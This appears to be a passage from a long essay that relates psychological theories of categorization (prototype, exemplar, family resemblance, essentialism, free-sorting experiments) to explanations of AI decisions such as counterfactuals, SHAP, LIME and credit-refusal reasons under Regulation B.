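The nearest counterfactual may also be unrealistic. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026) gives the example of a ten-year-old with a PhD. In the railway example, the three nearest counterfactuals to 0111 each have exactly two signs of danger, and no training scene does. If the software has to choose a scene from the training set, it must change two features instead of one, and three scenes again tie for nearest (0001, 0010 and 0100). A realistic counterfactual therefore makes the officer think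 that two features had to be different when one would have been enough.

### Reasons for refusing credit

American law requires lenders to explain some of their classifications. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles people to specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the rule that it is not enough to cite the lender's internal standards or a failure to reach a qualifying score.

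The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, says in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that lenders must disclose the principal reasons, and that these must accurately describe factors they considered or scored. There is no fixed number of reasons, but the agency thinks more than four are unlikely to help. Lenders do not have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so they can write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short.

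These duties have survived a period of deregulation. In May 2025 the agency withdrew two circulars on refusals that involve AI or complex algorithms, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. One of them had told lenders not to choose reasons from the CFPB's sample checklist if those reasons were inaccurate, but the commentary itself still requires accuracy. The agency then amended Regulation B in April 2026, with effect from 21 July. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) lists the subjects of the amendments as disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants, and special purpose credit programs, and does not include refusal reasons. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organizations sued over these amendments in October. A further rule in May removed refusal reasons from the data that lenders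 must report about small-business loans, but the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* mentions no change to what applicants are entitled to know.

The agency's accepted methods for choosing principal reasons suggest that a list of them is not a list of conditions the applicant failed to meet, although it looks like one. Suppose a lender approves anyone who meets at least three of four criteria: long residence, a steady job, low debt and a clean payment history. The ten patterns of digits can stand for ten applicants, with 1 for each criterion met. Applicant 1000 has lived at the same address for years but meets none of the other criteria, so the lender refuses the loan.

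One accepted method compares the refused applicant with people who passed at or just above the minimum score, and picks the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below their average. Four applicants passed by meeting exactly three criteria, and their average on every factor is 0.75. The refused applicant is 0.75 below that average on job, debt and payment history, so the method picks these three as the reasons. Another accepted method uses the average of all applicants, which is 0.5 on every factor, and picks the same three reasons.

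All three reasons are accurate, but the applicant could get the loan by fixing any two of them, and the lender does not have to mention this in the notice. A reason such as "length of residence" also does not mean that long residence is necessary, since the lender approved 0111 without it. Comparing someone with an average successful applicant is closer to prototype theory than to the classical theory, although the notice omits both the average and the weights.

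In some cases one reason is enough to explain a decision. If a lender automatically refuses anyone who is a minor or has declared bankruptcy, it has to disclose that specific factor. Being an adult is then a necessary condition for getting the loan.

Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that, from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan and let them correct mistakes. Nobody will then have to decide which reasons were principal, but a complete list of data alone does not show how much each item counted.

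### Adding up the features

Feature attribution gives every feature a score, positive if the feature contributed to the decision and negative if it counted against the decision. LIME, one of the best-known methods, makes many altered copies of the input and records how the system classifies them. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, giving more importance to copies that resemble the original. The weights in this sum are the explanation. LIME assumes that a sum describes the system well enough near the original input, even though the system as a whole may be far from additive.

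SHAP, another popular method, uses a formula from game theory for dividing a payment among people who have worked together. The calculation reveals the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected output, and averages these changes over every possible order. Suppose all sixteen railway scenes are equally common. Before the officer knows anything about a scene, the chance of an alarm is 5/16, or about 0.31. For 0111, the person's distance from the rails gets a score of about −0.17, and the three signs of danger get about 0.29 each. Added to the starting chance, these scores give 1, which means an alarm.

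These scores are much more informative than naming one feature, because they show that three features counted equally towards the alarm and one counted against it. But they are easy to misread as fixed weights. In 1111, walking scores only 0.17, although the system counts walking the same way in both scenes. The score is lower because the credit is now divided among four signs instead of three. A prototype in the psychological sense would give walking the same weight every time.

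The choice of features also affects the scores. Karolczak and Stefanowski note that even a trivial change in how the data represent a feature, such as dividing a continuous quantity into bands, can drastically change the scores. With images, the features are usually pixels or patches, and the software displays their scores as a heatmap. Mann points out that a heatmap highlights a region without specifying what matters about it, and that it cannot show the influence of properties such as brightness or contrast, which do not belong to any one region.

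Weight of evidence uses a sum that comes from probability theory. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, define it for some evidence e and a hypothesis h, such as a fever and the flu:

weight of evidence = log( P(e given h) / P(e given not h) )

If fever is twice as common among people with the flu as among people without it, then by Bayes' rule a fever doubles the odds of flu. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so a fever adds a weight of log 2 to the log odds of flu.

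In the ten railway scenes, each sign is four times as common among the dangerous scenes as among the safe ones, so its presence has a weight of log 4 (about 1.39) and its absence a weight of −1.39. If the features are independent within each category, the total for scene 0111 is −1.39 + 3 × 1.39, about 2.77, which corresponds to odds of 16 to 1 in favour of danger. This is the prototype model's total of 2 for the same scene, multiplied by log 4. At least in this simple form, an explanation by weight of evidence presents a category as a prototype.

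Alvarez-Melis and colleagues display the starting odds separately, because people tend to neglect how common something is. Half of the ten scenes are dangerous. If only one scene in a hundred were dangerous, the same evidence would make the probability of danger about 14 per cent instead of 94 per cent.

Their full formula calculates the weight of each feature given the features that came before it, so it does not assume independence. This takes account of features that tend to occur together, but it makes the individual weights depend on the order. No safe scene among the ten has two signs of danger, so whichever sign enters the calculation second rules out "safe" completely and gets an infinite weight. Either walking or headphones can therefore look decisive, depending on the order. A more cautious estimate would make the second sign's weight large instead of infinite, but the weights would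 still depend on the order.

When there are many possible categories, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues rule them out in stages. An explanation of a diagnosis might first give the evidence for a viral disease over a bacterial one, and then the evidence for flu over other viral diseases. This resembles definition by genus and differentia, except that no symptom has to be necessary at any stage.

### Stored examples and parts

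Some methods explain a category by showing examples of it. The software may cluster the training data and choose an item to represent each cluster. It can add "criticisms", which are items that the representatives describe badly. It can also find the stored examples most similar to a new case, called its nearest neighbours. Computer scientists often call representative examples prototypes, but psychologists would call them exemplars.

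The best representative of the dangerous railway scenes is 1111, since it differs from each of the others in only one feature. An officer who saw only this scene might think that all four signs must be present. If the display also includes 0000 as the representative safe scene, the officer can classify all ten training scenes by choosing the closer representative. However, the six scenes with two signs lie exactly halfway between the representatives, and the display doesn't show that the system treats them as safe.

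With nearest neighbours, the closest stored scene to 0111 is 0111 itself, followed by 1111. Six scenes then tie for third place, three of them dangerous and three safe. If the screen has room for only three pictures, an arbitrary choice among these six determines whether the officer sees any evidence against the alarm. This system only counts signs and doesn't use stored scenes to decide, so the nearest neighbours illustrate its decision but played no part in producing it.

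Mann's main objection is that examples have too many features. A photograph of a robin might show a red breast, a birch tree and a photographer's watermark. People tend to assume that the classifier responds to the bird, but it may have learned to respond to the background or the watermark. She contrasts such photographs with the drawings in a bird field guide, where the artist can leave out clutter and emphasize the features that identify a species. She wants explanations to resemble these drawings and calls such examples "exemplars", though psychologists use the word differently.

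Mann considers feature visualization the closest to this ideal among the methods she reviews. The software generates an image that gets the highest possible score for a category. This removes many accidental details, but the images look surreal when there are few constraints, and some irrelevant details return when the constraints are stronger. The image shows what the system responds to most strongly, which may be quite unlike any real member of the category.

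ProtoPNet, a neural network for classifying images, compares parts instead of whole pictures. During training it learns a set of prototypical parts for each category and links each part to a patch of a training image. For a new picture, it finds the patch that best matches each part, multiplies the similarity by a weight, and adds up the results. The explanation might be that a bird belongs to a certain species because its head and wing look like those in particular training images. These comparisons determine the network's decision, whereas nearest neighbours displayed afterwards do not.

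ProtoPNet combines two theories of categorization. Its parts come from individual examples, as in exemplar theory, while its weighted sum resembles a prototype model. A strong match on one part can make up for a weak match on another, so the design suits polythetic categories. The matches are still hard to interpret, because two wings might match in colour, shape or blurred background. Karolczak and Stefanowski mention an image classifier that used car reflectors to identify a species of bird.

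### The case for prototypes in tabular data

Karolczak and Stefanowski want researchers to use prototypes for tabular data, such as medical records or loan applications, where feature attribution is the usual method. They cite Eleanor Rosch's work on categories in support. As they describe her theory, people classify things by comparing them with a "mental centroid", a representative example of the category. People can compare a case with an example quickly and intuitively, whereas a list of scores for dozens of features makes them do mental arithmetic.

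They use "prototype" both for complete records and for prototypical parts. They think parts are more promising, because a person can take in a photograph at a glance but has to read a 500-column record one value at a time. A prototypical part of a table is a small group of features with particular value ranges. Their example of a "luxury property" has at least 250 square metres of space, lies within two kilometres of the city centre, and dates from 2020 or later. They hope a loan officer or doctor could recognize such a combination as a single idea. A combination that makes no sense, such as one linking an applicant's ID number with the time of day, should be a warning that the system has learned a shortcut.

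They also argue that prototypes supply information that other methods lack. Feature scores show which features matter, and counterfactuals show where the decision would change, but neither necessarily shows whether the system has seen similar cases before. The system may be guessing when a case is far from every prototype. Prototypes can also give people a safer target. The refused applicant 1000 could become 1110 and just qualify for the loan, but someone who aims for 1111 can fall short on one criterion and still get the loan.

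Karolczak and Stefanowski recommend showing examples alongside other explanations, and these are good reasons to do so. Their appeal to Rosch is less convincing, since she did not think of a prototype as a single best example. They also rely on only one theory of categorization, although complete records fit exemplar theory at least as well. Their description of a luxury property fits neither theory, because it sets three strict conditions. A house of 249 square metres would fail, however new and central it was. The description becomes a prototype in the psychological sense only if the system measures how closely a house matches it and lets one feature make up for another.

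Karolczak and Stefanowski concede that the supposed benefits to human thinking remain largely unproven in demanding real-world settings. They also know of no network that can discover generally useful prototypical parts in tables on its own. Parts of an image are patches of neighbouring pixels, but the columns of a table have no natural neighbours. Showing complete records is easier, but in medicine or finance it could expose people's private details.

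### Short reasons as a deliberate selection

Someone who gives a short reason may not be trying to define a category. People normally select a few causes when they explain something to each other, and Alvarez-Melis and colleagues recommend that explanations of AI also include only the most relevant facts. Mann makes a similar point about examples, which can't emphasize some of their features without playing down others. On this defence, "the person is close to the rails" explains why a situation is dangerous without trying to define danger, just as "he was tired" explains a car accident without trying to define one.

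The defence works well when both people know which cases the reason distinguishes. For example, an officer is watching someone walk at a distance from the rails, wearing headphones and facing away from the rails. This scene is 0011, and there is no alarm. When the person moves close to the rails, the scene becomes 1011 and the alarm goes off. If the officer asks why it went off just then, "the person is close to the rails" is a complete answer, because nothing else changed. If the officer sees only a single photograph of 1011, the same sentence is one of three equally good answers, and the officer cannot know that the system selected it from three.

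A selected reason can also be enough for only some purposes. A loan applicant who reads "payment history" can check the record for mistakes without knowing how the lender weighs it. An officer who has to predict the next alarm needs to know what happens when the selected feature is absent, which the selected reason leaves out. If the officer treats closeness as the rule, he or she will still make the mistakes on 0111 and 1000, even if the designer meant closeness only as a partial reason.

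A short explanation can also refer to several features. "Three of the four danger signs are present" is about as long as "the person is close to the rails", and an officer who knows the four signs and the threshold could use the first to predict the system's decision in all sixteen scenes. This works because the system gives equal weight to a few recognizable features. No such sentence can describe a neural network that gives unequal weights to thousands of features, so its designers have to leave something out, but they can at least tell people that they did.

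## Ratings and property lists for everyday categories

A designer choosing a form of explanation wants to know which theory of categorization fits the categories people already have. The simplest way to find out is to ask people what pieces of furniture have in common, how good an example of furniture a lamp is, and whether bookends count as furniture at all. Their answers show a lot about the categories, but less about how a person decides whether a particular object belongs to one.

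### What the members of a category share

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, collected lists of properties from 400 students. They used six common categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing) and chose 20 members of each, ranging from very good examples to poor ones (chairs to telephones, for furniture). Each student received the names of six items, one from each category, and had a minute and a half per item to write down its properties. Two judges then removed properties that were clearly false. They also added a property to an item's list if students had listed it for another item and it was obviously true of both.

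In two of the six categories, no listed property applied to all 20 members. The other four each had one property that all members shared, but in three of them that property also applied to many things outside the category, such as "you eat it" for fruit. So at most one category had a defining feature on its list, and no combination of listed features would define the others.

Rosch and Mervis then calculated a family-resemblance score for every item. A property's weight is the number of items in the category that have it, from 1 to 20, and an item's score is the sum of the weights of its properties. For example, each danger sign appears in four of the railway's five dangerous scenes, so the scene 1111 scores 16 and 0111 scores 12.

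Other students had already rated how well each item fitted their idea of its category. The ranking by score correlated closely with the ranking by typicality, from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. To check that overlap can cause typicality, Rosch and Mervis also taught 30 students made-up categories of letter strings. Strings that shared more letters with the rest of their category were easier to learn and faster to identify, and the students ranked them as better examples.

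People who heard Rosch and Mervis describe their results often insisted that the members of these categories must have many properties in common, even though they could not name one without a counterexample. The five most typical vehicles do have 36 properties in common, while the five least typical have 2. The numbers for clothing are 21 and 0. People who hear "clothing" and think of trousers and shirts will easily believe that a definition exists. A designer who tests a single-feature explanation on a few typical examples could make the same mistake.

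The lists have two weaknesses as evidence against definitions. First, the judges could not add a property that no student had listed, so the lists omit anything too obvious or too abstract to write down in 90 seconds. Smith and Medin could therefore be right to suggest that people have been looking for the wrong kind of feature. Second, the six categories are very broad. When students described pictures of cars, chairs, lamps and other narrower categories, they listed many more properties that all members shared. Some of the properties shared by all chairs may also belong to sofas or stools, but the case against common features is still stronger for furniture than for chairs.

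The ratings also cannot show what people have stored, because prototype and exemplar models both predict that 1111 is more typical than 0111, as does the family-resemblance score.

### Better and worse odd numbers

Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, asked whether graded ratings are evidence of family resemblance. They repeated two of Rosch's experiments with sports, vehicles, fruit and vegetables, and added four categories that seem to have strict definitions: odd numbers, even numbers, females and plane geometric figures. In all eight categories, people rated some members as better examples than others and were quicker to confirm that the better examples belonged. Adults will say, for instance, that 400 is a better even number than 798.

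Armstrong and colleagues asked a new group directly whether membership in each category was a matter of degree, to rule out the possibility that people think some numbers are more even than others. The group judged that categories such as odd number were well defined, but still gave their members graded ratings.

This result shows that a category can have a definition even when some of its members are more typical than others. It does not affect the evidence from the property lists, because the students listed no property that all furniture shares in the way that all odd numbers leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 2. Rosch and Mervis had also said that family resemblance could apply to categories with formal criteria, so the result does not contradict their account of what makes an example typical.

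Armstrong and colleagues outline a dual theory to explain their results. A concept might have a core, which determines what belongs, and a separate procedure for identifying members quickly. *Similarity-Based Categorization and Fuzziness of Natural Categories* (Hampton, 1998) discusses the example of a grandmother. White hair and home baking make a woman a typical grandmother, but she is a grandmother only if she is the mother of a parent. The dual theory works well here because everyone can state the core, but its supporters would still have to find a core for furniture.

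### Changing one's mind about membership

If an item's typicality doesn't determine whether it belongs to a category, researchers need to ask about membership separately. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, gave 30 students 540 pairs of words, such as "apple" and "fruit", and asked whether the first item belonged to the category named by the second. The same students answered again in another session, and 24 others rated typicality. Nearly everyone agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. They disagreed about intermediate items such as bookends, and many gave a different answer the second time.

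A textbook passage quoted in *Concepts Don't Work That Way* reports that the students changed their minds on 22 per cent of the intermediate items, but on less than 3 per cent of the best examples and clear non-members. They were evidently paying attention and were unsure only about certain items.

These changes of mind are more informative than the disagreements. If every student had a private definition of furniture, the students would disagree with each other, but each would give the same answer twice. The four railway officers who learned different rules showed this pattern, and only their average looked graded.

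Still, a student might apply one strict rule in the first session and another in the second. *Revealing criterial vagueness in inconsistencies* (2019) describes a similar experiment with 60 students and 132 pairs. A statistical analysis suggested that several of the inconsistencies arose because people used different criteria in the two sessions. For example, someone might count chess as a sport when thinking about competition but not when thinking about exercise. Borderline cases are therefore compatible with rules but hard to reconcile with one stable definition.

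People might also be inconsistent because a question without context gives them no reason to draw the boundary in any particular place. Hampton reports that he and Danièle Dubois tested this by giving only some people an elaborate scenario for their decisions. The scenario did not reduce disagreement or inconsistency. This is some evidence against Lupyan's idea that people impose a definition to suit their goals, although a different scenario might have had more effect.

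Hampton (1982), in *A demonstration of intransitivity in natural categories*, found another pattern that strict definitions rule out. People accepted general statements about categories despite knowing of counterexamples. For example, someone might agree that a car seat is a kind of chair and that chairs are furniture, but deny that a car seat is furniture. These judgments would contradict each other if being furniture were part of the definition of a chair. They are unsurprising if people judge each pair by similarity, because a car seat can resemble a chair in ways that have nothing to do with furniture.

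### One scale or two

Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith concluded from cases like the robin and the penguin that typicality and membership come from different psychological processes.

Hampton answers with a threshold model, in which a single scale of similarity could produce both membership judgments and typicality ratings. The proportion of people who accept an item stays near zero while its similarity to the category is low, rises steeply in the borderline region, and levels off near 100 per cent. Typicality can keep rising after that. He compares this to calling notes on a piano "high". Everyone may agree that all the notes near the top of the keyboard are high, but still consider the very highest a better example.

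This shows only that Osherson and Smith's conclusion doesn't follow. To test the model, Hampton used McCloskey and Glucksberg's results for 482 pairs in 17 categories. After he adjusted for differences between the categories, typicality ratings accounted for about 86 per cent of the variation in how likely people were to accept an item. Including obvious members and obvious non-members, such as "bee" for the category "bird", makes such a fit easier. But for the 324 items that between 5 and 95 per cent of people accepted, the correlation between the predicted and actual rates was still 0.85.

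The model predicted 36 items badly. Some of these errors probably have more to do with the ratings than with membership. People give low ratings to unfamiliar animals even when they accept them as animals, and they rate orange juice as fairly typical of fruit because it comes from fruit. Other exceptions are harder to explain if membership depends on similarity. People rated whales, dolphins and seals as much better examples of fish than their answers about membership would suggest, and tomatoes and olives as worse examples of fruit.

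Hampton thinks people may give more weight to appearance when they rate typicality and more to biology when they decide on membership. Lance Rips objects that a prototype theory whose weights can change between tasks could fit almost any result. The two judgements could then share a source only in a loose sense.

### Belief in a hidden nature

The whale example fits psychological essentialism, a theory Douglas Medin and Andrew Ortony proposed in 1989. It holds that people believe the members of a category have a hidden nature that makes them what they are, even if nobody can say what it is. Someone who knows no genetics may still be sure that something inside tigers makes them tigers. If so, students may leave a defining feature off their lists because they don't know what it is, and its absence proves very little.

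In a story by Rips, toxic waste makes a bird insect-like. People still considered the creature a bird, which supports essentialism. But Hampton points out that they could give only one classification, so they couldn't answer that it had been a bird and was now an insect.

In Hampton's own example, the offspring of two zebras is raised on an experimental diet and ends up looking and behaving just like a horse. Only a third of the people he asked said it was really a zebra. Similarly, a third accepted a fruit from an orange tree as an orange when it looked and tasted like a lemon. An essentialist could answer that unusual food or growing conditions might change something's hidden nature as well as its appearance. This reply is harder to make about water. Hampton cites Barbara Malt's finding that people consider a liquid's source and use, as well as its chemical composition, when they call it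 water.

People can believe that a category has a hidden nature without knowing where its boundary is. Hampton let 20 volunteers say that something was "only technically" a member of a category, or "technically not" one. For sharks, seahorses and tadpoles, some volunteers said the animal was "only technically" a fish and others said it was "technically not" one. These volunteers may well have believed that biologists have a definition of fish, but they did not agree on what it would include.

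### Mixed creatures and mixed objects

Several hundred students in Belgium classified imaginary animals and plants that combined features of two kinds. One creature might look and act like a crab and have offspring like a crab's, but have eyes with a structure normally found only in lobsters. The experimenters varied appearance, internal biology and offspring separately. They did the same with the appearance, original purpose and current use of man-made objects, such as a church that the community that built it now uses only as an art gallery.

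| Features that matched the category | Share who accepted the animal or plant |
|---|---|
| All three | 96% |
| All except internal biology | 84% |
| All except appearance | 63% |
| All except offspring | 51% |
| Offspring only | 30% |
| Appearance only | 22% |
| Internal biology only | 16% |

Most students did not treat current use, original purpose or appearance as necessary or sufficient. Current use mattered most for man-made objects. Acceptance fell from 95 per cent to 41 per cent when only the current use was wrong, to 79 per cent when only the original purpose was wrong, and to 84 per cent when only the appearance was wrong.

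The features also combined differently in man-made objects than in animals and plants. After a correction for the way percentages bunch up near 0 and 100, a mismatch in a man-made object had roughly the same effect whatever its other features were, as if people were adding up points. In animals and plants, a mismatch had less effect if the other two features were also wrong, which is closer to multiplying similarities. People tended to put mixed creatures in neither category, but they put some mixed objects in both.

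People may expect an animal's features to have a common hidden cause, so that one wrong feature makes them doubt the rest. That would support essentialism, but internal biology had the smallest effect of the three. Perhaps the structure of an eye does not seem deep enough to count as an animal's hidden nature. A person could add or multiply when comparing an item with either a prototype or remembered examples, so these results do not show whether people store prototypes or examples.

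### Typical for whom

Typicality also depends on who is judging and why. *Context and Structure in Conceptual Combination* (Medin and Shoben, 1988) describes an experiment by Lawrence Barsalou and a colleague in which American students rated how typical examples were from another point of view, such as that of a French person, a businessperson or a hippie. Students who took the same point of view agreed with each other, but they agreed little with students who took a different one. In another experiment, people read "Mary was very fond of ducks" faster if the previous sentence was about a bird swimming than if it was about a bird on a telephone wire.

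Medin and Shoben found that people consider small spoons more typical than large ones, but consider large wooden spoons more typical than small wooden ones. If size and material contributed separately to typicality, people would consider small wooden spoons more typical too. Letting the weights in a prototype depend on the situation therefore doesn't explain this result.

The reversal could come from a schema that records how size and material go together. It could also come from memories of individual spoons, if most of the wooden ones were large. The ratings are not enough to choose between these explanations, partly because nobody knows which spoons the raters have seen.

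## Free-sorting experiments

Ratings and property lists concern categories that people learned long ago, mostly from other people. To find out what categories people make for themselves, psychologists ask them to sort unfamiliar things into groups, with no right answer and no feedback. Adults usually sort by a single feature, although several researchers expected them to form groups with a family resemblance. This tendency is the best evidence that the single-feature assumption fits the way people think, but it depends heavily on the task.

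### Ten cartoon animals

In *Family Resemblance, Conceptual Cohesiveness, and Category Construction*, Medin, Wattenmaker and Hampson (1987) gave students at the University of Illinois drawings of ten cartoon animals. Each animal had an angular or round head, four or eight legs, spots or stripes, and a short or long tail. With each feature coded as 1 or 0, the set had the same structure as the ten railway scenes. The students looked at all ten animals, sorted them into two groups of five in a way that seemed natural or sensible, and wrote down how they had done it.

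One way to do this is a family-resemblance sort, which puts 1111 and the four animals most like it in one group and 0000 and the four most like it in the other. Another is a single-feature sort, which puts the four-legged animals in one group and the eight-legged ones in the other. Medin and colleagues compared the two by counting matching features. In the family-resemblance sort, an animal has an average of 9.6 matches with the rest of its own group and 6.4 with the other group, a difference of 3.2. For the single-feature sort, they give averages of 9.2 and 7.2, a difference of 2.0.

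The 9.2 seems to be a slip. It should be 8.8, because regrouping the animals cannot change how many matches an animal has with the other nine, and this total averages 16. The difference is therefore 1.6. The family-resemblance sort still scores better, but only if all the features count about equally. If one feature counts more than one and a half times as much as each of the others, sorting by that feature scores better.

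No student made a family-resemblance sort. All of them sorted by one feature.

### Attempts to change the result

Medin and colleagues then tried to make sorting by family resemblance more attractive. They increased the number of features to six, but 19 of 20 students still used only one. When they drew every long tail differently, as in nature, and told students to use all the features, every student still used only one.

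They also replaced the drawings with descriptions of women, such as "careless, relaxed, gullible, affectionate". Of the 16 students who sorted these descriptions, seven sorted by a single trait and one made a family-resemblance sort, explaining the groups as loving housewives and working women. Another 24 students memorized the descriptions and then sorted the names. Ten of them sorted by a single trait, and none made a family-resemblance sort.

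In another experiment, students were told that the animals belonged to two genetically related groups and asked to consider how each feature might help an animal survive. Some also learned which animal was best adapted to living on the surface of the water and which to living at the bottom. These animals, 1111 and 0000, were the prototypes of the two groups. Yet 49 of the 50 students sorted by one feature. Many of them then explained their groups by describing the advantages of several features, including ones they had not used for sorting.

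Finally, the experimenters gave each feature three values but asked for two equal groups, so that no single feature could divide the animals neatly. Of 41 students, 14 found a way to use one feature anyway. Some looked for tiny differences among the medium-length tails, and one student sorted by how far each drawing was from the top of the card. Many others began with one feature and then adjusted the groups, using rules such as "four legs, or eight legs and a square head". Eight students produced the family-resemblance groups, but only one of them described sorting by resemblance.

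The researchers had not checked beforehand whether all the features were equally noticeable, so some may have stood out more and influenced the sorting. But that would not explain why students looked for differences that were barely visible. Medin and colleagues also point to experiments from the 1960s by Shiro Imai and Wendell Garner, who measured how similar their items looked and still found that people did not sort by overall similarity.

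### Features that belong together

The students had no reason to think a round head was related to a long tail. In real categories, features are often connected. For example, birds' wings and hollow bones help them fly, and flying helps them reach nests in trees.

To test whether such connections matter, Medin and colleagues wrote descriptions of patients in which the symptoms in each of two pairs always occurred together. For example, dizziness might always occur with earache, and a sore throat with a skin rash. An ear infection could explain the first pair, but the second is harder to explain. Of 38 students, 21 sorted the descriptions by the easily linked pair, seven by the other pair, and four by a symptom in neither pair. With descriptions of animals, 16 of 24 participants sorted by the easily linked pair, such as bright colours and poison.

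This supports the theory-based view, but it is not evidence of family resemblance, because everyone in a group has both linked symptoms, and either symptom could define the group.

The researchers then used descriptions of women with the same structure as the ten cartoon animals, but with traits related to being outgoing or shy. Three of 12 students made a family-resemblance sort when the same few words recurred in the descriptions, compared with ten of 14 when each description used mostly different words for similar traits. Telling students that half the women were extroverts and half introverts also helped, as eight of 13 made such a sort even though the words recurred. Less obvious themes worked badly, with only four of 28 students making the intended groups when told that the women were spies and truck-stop waitresses.

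Drawings could also have a theme. When 24 students heard that half of the animals in a set of drawings could fly, nine sorted them by family resemblance, and some of those nine said they had picked the best example and compared the others with it. Fourteen still sorted by one feature, most often feathers or hair.

Some of the students described their groups as people who were or weren't fun to be with, and a defender of the single-feature assumption could argue that this was a deeper single feature. That may be a fair description of what the students were doing, but it doesn't help much with explanations. Whether someone is fun to be with is a judgement based on several traits, none of them required, so anyone checking it has to go back to those traits.

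### One feature first, leftovers afterwards

Ahn and Medin (1992), in *A Two-Stage Model of Category Construction*, propose that people can produce groups with a family resemblance while trying to sort by a single feature. In the first stage, a person picks the most noticeable feature and uses its extreme or most common values to start the groups, such as large things and small things. In the second stage, the person may put each leftover item, such as a medium-sized thing, with the group it resembles most overall, or may keep sorting by size alone.

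To test the model, Ahn and Medin made starfish-like figures that varied in size, number of arms, colour and type of edge. Each feature had three values, written here as 0, 1 and 2. Two of their sets were:

- Set A: 0000, 0001, 0010, 0100, 1000 and 2222, 2221, 2212, 2122, 1222
- Set B: 0000, 0001, 0020, 0100, 2000 and 2222, 2220, 2212, 2022, 1222

In each line, the items before "and" form one family-resemblance group and the items after it form the other.

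Suppose someone starts by sorting Set A on the first feature. Four items have a 0 there and four have a 2, which leaves 1000 and 1222. If the person considers overall similarity in the second stage, they put 1000 with the 0s and 1222 with the 2s, which produces a family-resemblance sort. In Set B, the person puts 2000 with the 2s in the first stage, although it has more in common with the 0s. The second stage cannot correct this mistake because it only deals with leftover items.

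Students could make groups of any size. Of the 20 who sorted Set A, 55 per cent made a family-resemblance sort and the rest used one feature. All 20 who sorted Set B used one feature. Other people had rated how similar the figures were, and a standard clustering program run on each person's ratings found the family-resemblance groups in both sets. Anderson's rational model usually found them in Set B too. Similarity alone therefore cannot explain why the students sorted the two sets differently.

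In a second test, Ahn and Medin required groups of equal size, which ruled out one of the strategies for leftovers in Set A. Both leftovers in that set have a 1 on the chosen feature, so someone who considers only that feature will put them in the same group and end up with groups of six and four. All ten students who received Set A made a family-resemblance sort, and all ten who received Set B still used one feature.

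The model gives a reason to be careful about inferring how people think from the groups they make. No student who produced the family-resemblance groups described sorting by overall similarity, and one described the two stages almost exactly. When students could make as many groups as they liked, they no longer had to fit leftover items into existing groups, and none made a family-resemblance sort, while 70 per cent sorted by one feature. The two-stage process resembles learning a rule and its exceptions in RULEX, except that nobody tells the sorter which items are exceptions. The model does not explain what makes a feature noticeable, and it applies best to items that people know nothing about.

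### One card at a time

Outside a laboratory, people rarely see all the members of two categories at once. Glenn Regehr and Lee Brooks thought that seeing them all together encouraged people to look for a simple rule, so in 1995 they tried another procedure. They put two standards on a table, one for each category, and asked people to place the remaining cards one by one with whichever standard seemed natural. People had sorted the same items by one feature when they saw them all together, but under the new procedure most sorts were by family resemblance.

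Milton and Wills (2004), in *The Influence of Stimulus Properties on Category Construction*, repeated this with drawings made of four separate geometric shapes. Eleven of 14 people made a family-resemblance sort, counting those who misplaced one card. With drawings of butterflies, only three of 14 did, and ten sorted by one feature. The results were the same for another 14 people who first had to match 20 butterflies into identical pairs, which required noticing every feature, so overlooked features did not explain the difference.

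The parts of a butterfly are joined, whereas the geometric shapes had gaps between them. To see whether this mattered, Milton and Wills drew lamps with their parts either joined or separated. Of 36 people, 12 sorted by family resemblance when the parts were joined, compared with 24 of 36 when they were separated. Joining the parts should have helped if people sorted by a quick overall impression, whereas gaps make the features easier to count. Milton and Wills therefore suggest that people consider the features one after another and count which standard has more of them, much as the railway's system counts signs of danger.

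Counting takes time, so if people make family-resemblance sorts by counting, they should make fewer under time pressure. Milton, Longmore and Wills (2008), in *Processes of Overall Similarity Sorting in Free Classification*, gave people either 15 minutes or 30 seconds to sort ten cards. Seven of the 12 people given 15 minutes made a family-resemblance sort, compared with one of the 12 given 30 seconds. In a longer experiment on a computer, the share of such sorts fell from 58 to 18 per cent when each picture appeared for about one second instead of four. *The effect of time pressure and the spatial integration of the stimulus* also reports more overall-similarity sorting under low time pressure. It found that separating the parts of the stimulus helps more when people have plenty of time, as one would expect if they are counting.

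Mental load has a similar effect. Wills, Milton and colleagues (2013), in *Is Overall Similarity Classification Less Effortful Than Single-Dimension Classification?*, asked some people to count the even numbers in a stream of spoken numbers while they sorted pictures of lamps. Family-resemblance sorts fell from 63 to 14 per cent. They fell from 38 to 9 per cent when each lamp appeared for only 0.3 seconds, and from 41 to 2 per cent in a version that used pictures of boats and kept the standards on the screen. People with more working memory were more likely to make family-resemblance sorts from the start, and telling people to be meticulous made such sorts more common.

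Some people who could no longer sort by family resemblance produced sorts with no clear pattern instead of switching to a single feature. In the first of these experiments, sorts with no clear pattern rose from 3 to 35 per cent, while single-feature sorts rose from 34 to 52 per cent, an increase that could have been due to chance. An officer who has learned to count four signs of danger might similarly rely on one sign when watching several screens, or might become erratic.

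Older experiments had seemed to show the opposite, that hurried or distracted people rely more on overall similarity. Most of them used three items, A, B and C. A and B were identical in one feature, such as size, but very different in another, such as brightness. B and C were fairly similar in both. People had to choose the two that went together best, and researchers counted A and B as the choice based on one feature. Wills and colleagues object that people couldn't predict which feature would be identical in each trio, so they had to check both every time, and choosing A and B saved them no effort.

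This objection does not rule out a quick impression of similarity at a very early stage. In two further experiments, Milton and colleagues varied the display time and found that overall-similarity sorting did not simply increase with it. They suggest that people first take in one feature, then form an impression of the whole, then analyse its parts, and only later have time to count them.

Milton, McLaren and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of pre-exposure on overall similarity categorization*, found that having already encountered the items also made people more likely to sort them by overall similarity. This may be one reason everyday categories look so different from those that students make in a few minutes.

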